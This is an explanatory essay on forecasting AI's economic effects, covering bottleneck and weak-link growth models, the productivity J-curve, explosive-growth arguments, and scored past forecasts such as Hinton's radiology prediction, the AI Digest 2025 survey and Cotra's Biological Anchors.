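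AI can also create a new bottleneck task, which is checking its output. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that somebody has to do this wherever a person is accountable for the work, and that it takes much of the expertise AI was supposed to replace. If AI does half of a job almost instantly but checking takes 20% of the whole job's original time, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4, instead of 2. If checking takes as long as that half of the job used to, there is no gain. Frey's example is a court motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that cited cases AI had invented, which the firm's own reviewers missed and opposing counsel found. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and later lack people who can check. The argument is weaker where checking is easy, as it is for code with good automatic tests.

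Handing work between people and AI also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps without a person in between. If AI can do the first and third steps but not the second, a person has to do the second, and the work is handed over twice. Once AI is good enough at the second step, the person no longer has to do it and both handovers disappear. In this model, steady improvements in AI quality therefore produce uneven gains in productivity.

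### Weak links in a whole economy

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, uses this comparison to introduce *weak links*, or tasks that are bottlenecks for a whole economy. Someone in 1970 who correctly forecast the price of computing would have had good reason to expect a boom, but US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

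How much weak links matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task's output with more of another's. At zero it cannot do so at all, like a car maker with plenty of engines and no tyres. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP:

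output multiplier = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is Amdahl's formula with infinitely fast AI. When σ is 1 or more, infinite productivity at any one task makes total output infinite.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
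| 95% of GDP | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Each row assumes the same AI capability, at a level beyond any real forecast, but the GDP gain depends heavily on σ, which no benchmark measures. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and find that infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would raise GDP by only about 19%. With a σ of 0.75, the same AI would more than triple GDP.

Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy also suggests that the share of work machines do matters more than how well they do it. If businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, but the machines had kept improving, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate falls to 57% when σ is 0.1. It also relies on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks each industry had automated and when.

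They then simulate the future, with AI automating research as well as production. In one version, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have across US business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

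For the slower version, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last few per cent of tasks: that machines take over all of them, that machines never take over the last 3%, or that machines take them over ever more slowly without quite finishing. The first assumption leads to explosive growth and the second to near stagnation, but the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If this is roughly right, forecasters could not tell which future they were in from decades of growth statistics.

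Other writers expect automation much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040 (apparently in a later draft), but itself predicts at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones himself calls faster growth "distinctly possible".

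Weak links slow some effects of AI, but Jones points out in the working-paper version of his article that they may bring risks forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that excels only at software engineering might add little to GDP and still let someone hack a financial system.

### When agents learn to work together

Most benchmarks test one AI system at a time, but people in companies work in groups. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind build a model around this difference. They separate *competence*, or skill at particular tasks, from *coordination*, or how well workers or AI agents combine their efforts. In their model, more competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

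Their worked example has a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. The job needs both skills, so the overall rating is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays close to the lower one. Each person alone rates 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and rates 5. An AI could therefore beat the average person on a test of individuals and still perform worse than ordinary teams. When they add such an AI to the example, everyone keeps their job, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because the AI's output lowers prices. Imas expects real effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

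Coordination has a threshold. In the example, the most productive size for a firm is

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of its members. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, about 17 when c is 0.9 and 174 when c is 0.99. Once c exceeds 1 there is no best size, since a bigger firm always produces more per member, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over. Someone who watched c rise from 0.75 to 0.9 would have seen firms get somewhat bigger and would have had little warning of what came next.

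The researchers compare two ways people lose work, in a version of the example where people will not work for less than the cost of running an AI. In the first, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its 4.58 specialists (the model allows fractions of a worker), and the last of them leaves when skills reach about 3.3. In the second, task skills stay at 4 while coordination rises. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once because all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms.

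Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and the exact numbers come from formulas they chose for convenience. They argue that current AI is poor at coordination, which would help explain why large gains in skill have changed the economy so little. They cite a 2025 study in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when handing work over. But these failure rates don't measure c, and nobody knows how close c is to 1 for current systems.

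### Electric motors and the J-curve

An economy may take decades to realise even the gains a model allows. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove each machine by a belt. Machines had to stand near the shaft, often on several floors, and a fault in it could stop them all. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came after engineers gave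 each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and switch one off without stopping the others. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked.

Firms that adopt AI also spend on reorganising jobs, cleaning up data and training staff, which economists call *complementary investment*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that much of this investment does not appear in official statistics, which therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

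A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity, because they count the ten people's time but not the value of what they are building. Later all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Statisticians then record a rise of a third, from 90 to 120, with no apparent investment behind it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would put US TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

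Factory owners waited decades for most of the gains from electricity, whereas the delay in the J-curve is partly a measurement error, because firms build something valuable that statisticians do not count. Both delays make weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because the figures could mean that firms are investing in reorganisation or that the technology does not help them much. Data on what firms spend on training and redesign could help distinguish the two, although a firm can also spend heavily on a reorganisation that fails.

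AI may be adopted faster than electricity was. AI Frontiers says computers took 20 years to be adopted, and suggests that AI could speed up its own adoption by handling compliance work and regulatory applications. AI can also help write the software that connects it to a firm's existing systems. This help would shorten some parts of the process much more than others, and as Amdahl's formula shows, the parts that speed up least would limit the total time saved.

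### When machines can do every job

In the models with small effects, a shortage of workers for the remaining tasks eventually limits what more machines can add. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider what happens when machines end that shortage by replacing labour in production, including the production of more machines.

In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each produces. The stock of machines then grows at a yearly rate of

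saving rate × A − rate at which machines wear out

Suppose machines produce output worth half their own value each year, owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years, even if AI doesn't improve any further. If the machines also get better each year, the growth rate keeps rising. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages could rise or fall.

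One objection is that land and raw materials would run out. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to things an economy cannot build more of. That share is now about 67%, mostly labour, so technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced labour and only a fixed factor such as land remained, receiving 5% of income, the same progress would produce growth of 20%. But growth would eventually stop if the economy could not make up for scarce land with more machines.

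Full automation would not require fast progress in AI, because rising wages make it worth building machines that were once too expensive. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth at some point, as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu add in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that new ideas could make growth from AI accelerate. If an economy doubled its workers and machines but had no new ideas, its output would roughly double. But more workers also produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, so output more than doubles. Human populations don't grow just because output does, but the number of AI workers could, because their owners can spend the extra output on more chips. The new AI workers would then produce more output and more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation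 and production bottlenecks, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

This argument depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found that US research productivity halves every 13 years. Keeping growth constant therefore takes about 5% more research effort each year. An AI workforce could expand much faster than that, but it would use up the easier ideas sooner. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not cause explosive growth, while automating production would.

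*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the feedback within AI research, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. Progress can keep accelerating itself only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and its work per chip also grows fast enough. These conditions resemble s and k in Amdahl's formula. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli found that both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and that the efficiency condition was usually harder to meet. Even when both hold, the result is better AI, which still has to be put to use in the rest of the economy before it has wider effects.

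*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which advances in one field help others. In this model, economic growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation proceeds fast enough.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, raises a separate objection to cautious estimates. It argues that most of AI's future value will come from tasks it cannot yet do, and that Acemoglu's calculation describes only a better version of existing language models. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that included neither programming nor mathematics, two of AI's most important abilities by 2025.

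Erdil's objection to the first of Acemoglu's inputs seems right, because a calculation for the next ten years should not treat the list of tasks AI can do as fixed. But the objection corrects only the capability forecast. An AI that can do all cognitive work would go far beyond what Acemoglu assumed, yet in Jones and Tonetti's model it would raise output by only 19%. In Trammell and Korinek's model, machines can do physical work too. The gap between the two results depends heavily on robots and on any tasks people refuse to hand over, and scores in mathematics and programming are little help in predicting either.

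### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

| Model | What it has to assume | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI's range of tasks grows little in ten years, and savings on easy tasks are a fair guide to the rest | Early studies measured savings on easy tasks; the range of tasks has already grown |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks remain hard to substitute for one another, and automation follows a historical pattern | Economists have estimated substitution between labour and capital, but not directly between tasks |
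| Imas and colleagues | Firms grow and shrink with coordination as in their formula | Studies show that groups of AI agents often fail, but nobody has located the threshold |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Firms are building valuable assets that statisticians miss | Estimates exist for computers and software; for AI it is too early to see the later rise |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines can replace labour in production, and resources do not stop growth | Labour and capital do not yet substitute this easily; resources receive under 5% of income |

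The weak-links model has the longest record of evidence, since US growth stayed close to 2% through 150 years of major inventions. Jones and Tonetti also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between labour and capital, but they explain that this differs from the elasticity between tasks because businesses can respond to expensive labour by automating more. All of this evidence comes from a period when people always had to do some of the work. It supports a small effect while that remains true, but cannot show what would happen afterwards. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about the 2% trend, which is recent because growth sped up greatly with the Industrial Revolution.

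AI Frontiers proposes several tests that do not require waiting for GDP to change. If Acemoglu is right about hard tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' and teachers' wages hold up. If institutions are the main obstacle, adoption should stall in heavily regulated industries. If AI can automate discovery, research output should start to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. Amdahl's formula suggests also measuring the share of working time in a finished process that still needs a person. Reducing that share from 50% to 45% would raise output by at most about a tenth, while reducing it from 10% to 5% could double output.

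## Past forecasts scored on both capabilities and consequences

Few forecasters write down both what AI will be able to do and what effects that will have, with numbers and a deadline for each. When they do, anyone can check later which prediction was wrong.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The fullest record comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The questions covered five benchmarks, the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. AI Digest, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later compared the predictions with the results.

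| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
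| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.)

The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain it. The answer fell within 81% of the benchmark ranges but only 58% of the revenue ranges, so respondents' revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

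The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% when the previous record was 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24%, so o3 exceeded it a year early. People who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the combined median.

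Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated baseline. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the forecast 27-point gain to the correct figure would have given 72%, still ten points below the actual score. Some respondents also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

An outdated baseline hurt the revenue forecasts more. Respondents saw a baseline of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12), but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline shown. The same multiple of the correct figure is about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating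 growth, as revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

Some people may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Of the 33 who explained their answers, two clearly made this mistake and nine clearly did not. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question, but it made no difference because she had multiplied the baseline by a growth rate. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she points out is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI forecasters.

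Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, as measured by Gallup's regular question asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. This is a demanding measure, since someone can worry about AI and still name the cost of living. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a different Gallup poll, in which 27% of workers feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A forecast of growing unease could therefore look right or wrong depending on the poll used to score it.

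### Risk ratings and the limits of the sample

OpenAI rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would too. Both rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they did not expect that a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

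The fourth area, persuasion, has no result because OpenAI dropped it when revising its rating system in April 2025. After that revision, Binksmith and colleagues thought they would have to leave the weapons question unresolved too. Epoch AI later resolved that question as yes, judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition.

The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the three questions with results, the medians score (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or about 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, and the ratings are closer to capability than to consequences, because OpenAI can raise a rating without anyone having come to harm.

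The survey's sample and scope limit how far these results generalise. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. More importantly, all 421 respondents forecast the same year, and only the revenue and Gallup questions concerned consequences. The errors on those two questions were in opposite directions, so the survey gives no reason to adjust every forecast of consequences up or down.

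Benchmark forecasts can also be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded soon afterwards that the experts had substantially underestimated progress.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it closed on 25 January, and final scores won't be available until the end of the year. In a personal forecast in January, Cotra predicted that the same three companies would have annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August. Her forecast will therefore probably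 be too low for a second year, even though she knew about the first miss.

The revenue figures are uncertain. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion. The correction doesn't undermine You and Bye's August total, which included just over $40 billion from OpenAI. Still, the $20 billion discrepancy is larger than the median forecast for all three companies a year earlier.

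### Radiologists ten years later

Hinton also forecast both a capability and its consequence, predicting that software would outperform radiologists and that hospitals would then need no new ones. The capability prediction quickly came true on test images but is harder to confirm in hospitals, where models often lose accuracy.

Some of the best evidence from routine care comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women received Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones. Radiologists with the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with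 73.8% in the standard service, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, though chance could explain that difference. In an earlier analysis, the researchers found that the software cut reading work by 44%.

This result is far better than that of the mammography software of the 1990s, which led to more biopsies without detecting more cancers. It does not quite confirm the first half of Hinton's forecast, because a radiologist still read every image. The trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus a machine, and did not test the machine alone.

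Even a saving this large would not have made radiologists unnecessary. Reading took 36% of radiologists' working time in the three hospitals Mousa describes. If software cut all of that reading time by 44%, the total saving would be 0.44 × 0.36, or about 16%, and each radiologist could handle about 19% more cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, more than the saving would have covered. American hospitals would probably save less time in breast screening, because most of the Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader, and in the US one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

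In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every finding and decide whether it is real. A company co-founded by Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, claims that its software saves close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports.

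Demand for radiology staff remains strong. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa. In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) write in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size should have. Both run training programmes for such jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, but the estimate comes from a separate labour-data company.

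People disagree about which step in Hinton's reasoning failed. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the law and malpractice insurance. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, seems to agree. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him saying that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim the article disputes. If Katz is right, radiologists' jobs depend on rules that a legislature could change, and employment might fall quickly if it did.

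The rules cannot fully explain why employment has grown. They already allow software to assist a doctor, yet only about half of American radiologists use AI, and more probably would if it saved them a lot of time. Rising demand and the other two-thirds of the job seem sufficient to explain the growth so far. The rules matter more for future employment, because they keep hospitals from finding out how many radiologists they could do without.

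### Jobs at risk of computerisation

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation (a probability above 70%), perhaps within a decade or two. Readers treated this estimate of what computers could do as a forecast of what would happen to jobs, a leap that Hinton had made himself. To produce the estimate, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning specialists first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to those judgements, using each occupation's need for dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations.

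Frey and Osborne explicitly declined to forecast how many jobs would be lost, because the number that employers actually automate also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Many people still took their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses.

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD used a later risk measure that builds on Frey and Osborne's approach. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew in all 21 countries they studied. It grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel found little sign that job losses had sped up in American occupations that commentators often describe as threatened.

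So the ratings had some value as a ranking, but hardly any as a guide to how many jobs would disappear. Even the ranking deserves only limited credit, because routine jobs had been declining for decades before 2013, and a forecaster who simply extended that trend would have predicted much of the same pattern.

The capability ratings have also aged badly in places. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of being computerisable, mathematicians about 5% and developers of software applications about 4%. By August 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, while most taxis still had drivers. (Doctors got 0.4%, three years before Hinton's speech. On employment, that was the better forecast.)

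### One growth rate in a thirty-year forecast

A forecast can also fail before anyone deploys a system. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) was for several years the most influential attempt to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when developers could afford that much. Its central estimate for AGI's arrival was in the 2050s.

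In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that more computation would keep producing better AI. She also came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But most current estimates for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and her central date now looks about twenty years too late.

Most of the error came from *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a rate of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a problem that researchers could not measure and work on directly.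 Later research suggested the opposite, that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simplest improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

The mistake was so costly because growth compounds. *Effective computation* is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Cotra's assumptions had it growing 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve factors of ten. If effective computation grows g-fold each year, that takes

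12/log₁₀(g) years

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

The table is a simplification, and Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected spending growth to slow. It still shows why the rate of algorithmic progress mattered so much. Critics had mostly attacked the biological comparisons used to estimate the required computation, some of which were strange (one counted every calculation in every animal brain in evolutionary history). But overestimating that computation tenfold delays the date by less than two years at the forecast growth rate, while using the wrong rate for algorithmic progress delays it by about nine.

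Alexander reports that the date moved from 2043 to 2030 when John Crox put the corrected figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model. One early critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had noticed that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, objected that Cotra had used single values for such rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra's model put the chance of a date as early as today's median forecast below 10%.

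The verdict is provisional because it compares an old forecast with current opinion about an event that has not happened. If AGI does not arrive until the 2050s, Cotra's critics will have been wrong. For now, her record is almost the reverse of Hinton's. She was roughly right about an economic question, how companies would spend their money, and wrong about a technical trend.

### Forecasts that came true

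People retell Hinton's forecast because it failed so visibly, which makes famous cases like it a poor guide to how often forecasts fail. A complete list of predictions, such as the one in the State of AI Report, is a better guide. This annual industry review ends each edition with about ten predictions and publicly grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. If people retold each wrong prediction five times as often as each of the others, wrong predictions would make up 71% of the retellings, despite being only a third of the list.

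State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists successful technical and social predictions, including the spread of transformers (the design behind language models) to image recognition and cloud computing companies' large investments in AI developers. The forecasters also predicted an American backlash against data centres. It became a campaign issue, but they gave themselves only partial credit because they had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. The forecasters chose their own questions and marked their own answers, which weakens the record. A correct technical prediction one year and a correct social one the next are also little evidence of whether anyone can predict social effects from technical progress.

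*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, came closer to getting both capabilities and consequences right. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by late 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It also correctly predicted that coding agents would change programmers' work while agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users.

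However, progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Progress on the length of coding tasks matched the project's underlying model but was a third slower than in its published graph, which contained an error.

Revenue therefore matched the forecast even though some capabilities came later than predicted. The most likely explanation is that customers paid more for a given level of capability than the scenario implied, which offset the error in the capability forecast. The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but the revenue figure is easy to check against outside reports. The same pattern may be continuing in 2026, for which the scenario puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion. You and Bye cite a report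 that Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the end of July.

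## What experts expect when AI progress is taken as given

Someone who predicts that AI will add one percentage point to growth may expect weak AI with large effects or powerful AI with small ones. A conditional forecast, which assumes a certain level of capability, shows which of these they expect. If two people still disagree after making the same assumption, they probably disagree about the consequences of that capability.

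METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried the method on a small scale with eight AI experts and ten superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). For example, METR asked them to suppose that by 2027 AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast.

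The gap between two conditional forecasts can reflect more than the effect of AI. For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow both AI and the economy, so people who suppose rapid AI progress may predict higher growth partly because they are also supposing that there was no war. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which applies the method to harms, claims only to "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds. Also, only one of the suppositions can come true, so nobody can ever score the forecasts based on the others.

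### Three levels of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues applied conditional forecasting to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

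Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
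- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional's pay. Respondents therefore had to assume that AI works outside the laboratory and is affordable, which removes much of the measurement gap. They did not have to assume that anyone uses it, and Karger and colleagues told them that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay adoption. If the scenarios had also specified adoption, they would have included part of what the researchers wanted respondents to predict.

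Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario more often than the others, not the chance of the scenario itself. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, and had reported the answers as probabilities. If everybody is sure that 20% of the panel will choose rapid progress and 60% will choose moderate progress, that method gives rapid progress a probability of 20%, even though it has almost no chance of coming first. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out, according to an update to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem, but they showed respondents percentages from an earlier panel, which may have influenced the answers.

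### Powerful AI and ordinary growth

The chances in the table are averages, and the growth rates are median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

| Progress by 2030 | Economists: chance | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | AI experts: chance | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 45.9% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
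| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 16.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | | 2.5% | 3.0% |

These figures are evidence only of what people believe AI will do to the economy, since experts can agree closely and still be wrong.

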